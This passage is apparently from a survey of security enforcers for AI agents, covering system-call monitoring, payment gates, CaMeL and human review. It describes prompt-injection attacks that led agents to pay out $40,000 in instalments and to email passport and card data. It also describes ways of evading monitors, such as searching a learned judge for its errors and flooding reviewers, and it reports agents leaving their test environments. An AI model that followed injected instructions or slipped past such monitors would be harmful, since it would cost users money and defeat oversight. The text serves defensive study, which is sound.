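An agent can also do the same thing in many ways, such as deleting a file with a shell command, a line of Python, a test script or someone else's tool. Joos and Pradel's enforcer, AgentBouncer, therefore checks system calls, the requests that every program has to make to the operating system before it can access a file or the network. Checking at this shared point makes it easier to ensure that every action passes through the shield. But a system call carries little information about its purpose, so AgentBouncer uses a language model to judge whether each unfamiliar call is safe and necessary.

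AgentBouncer cut the success rate of 340 attacks from 99.4% to 10.6%. The agent completed about as many tasks as before but took 47 seconds longer per task. These are good results, but AgentBouncer's judge is itself a learned shield, so an attacker could search for its errors.

There are fewer routes when the agent has only a few fixed tools. In the banking tests of Yu and colleagues, seven of the nine kinds of attack depended on paying a recipient the user had not chosen. One attack hid private data in the subject line of a zero-dollar transfer. The gate did not read the subject line, but it stopped the transfer because the recipient was unknown.

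The hardest part is defining harm. The same payment may be a bill or a theft, depending on what the user wanted, and the call doesn't show what that was. In the tests with Llama 3.3, an injected instruction led the agent to send $40,000 in four instalments to a payee in the account's history, although the user had only asked a question. In another test, the agent emailed the user's passport and credit-card numbers to an address the user had named for a different purpose. The gate enforced its rules correctly in both cases, but those rules allowed the actions.

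The remaining guarantees are narrow. A gate can block every payment to an account that appears in neither the user's request nor the transaction history, whichever model drives the agent. In the banking tests, every attempt to pay the attacker's account failed with both models. CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data cannot add steps to the plan, but the plan itself may still do harm, and the data can still determine which planned branch the agent takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues also note that CaMeL's current interpreter misses some indirect dependencies between values.

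A narrow guarantee can still be more useful than a good average, because attackers can try again. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* finds that repeated attacks eventually succeed almost every time against defences that depend on a model's own resistance, but that against a sound monitor the success rate levels off at what can be achieved through actions the policy permits. Most of the attacks that still succeed involve manipulation within the rules, as with the four instalments.

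Designers can look for such gaps without relying on the model's good behaviour. *Sapien* (2026) assumes that an attacker already controls the agent and tests whether any sequence of permitted tool calls reaches the attacker's goal. In part of the test, another language model searches for such a sequence. This search may have missed an attack even if it finds none, whereas the safety game covers every state of a finite model.

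Many enforcers pass doubtful cases to a person. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* finds that this helps only behind a deterministic monitor. Too many requests tire the reviewer, and an attacker can flood the reviewer with them. A fixed limit on requests restores a bound on the damage. Unwanted activations in a cockpit cause a similar problem, because each one makes pilots less willing to trust the next.

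### Records from deployed agents

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments. Stanciuc (2026) reported in December that European regulators were examining the companies' answers (*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Such incidents become public when a company discloses them or someone notices the damage. A list of public incidents is not enough to calculate a failure rate, because it omits the incidents nobody noticed and the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

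An operator's own logs have a similar gap. They record which calls an enforcer refused but do not identify the harmful calls it let through. The number of refusals is also a poor measure of attacks prevented, since many refused calls are harmless. To estimate how much harm an enforcer prevents, an operator would have to randomly assign comparable tasks to agents with and without it, then check both groups' results for harm using a method that does not rely on the enforcer's rules.
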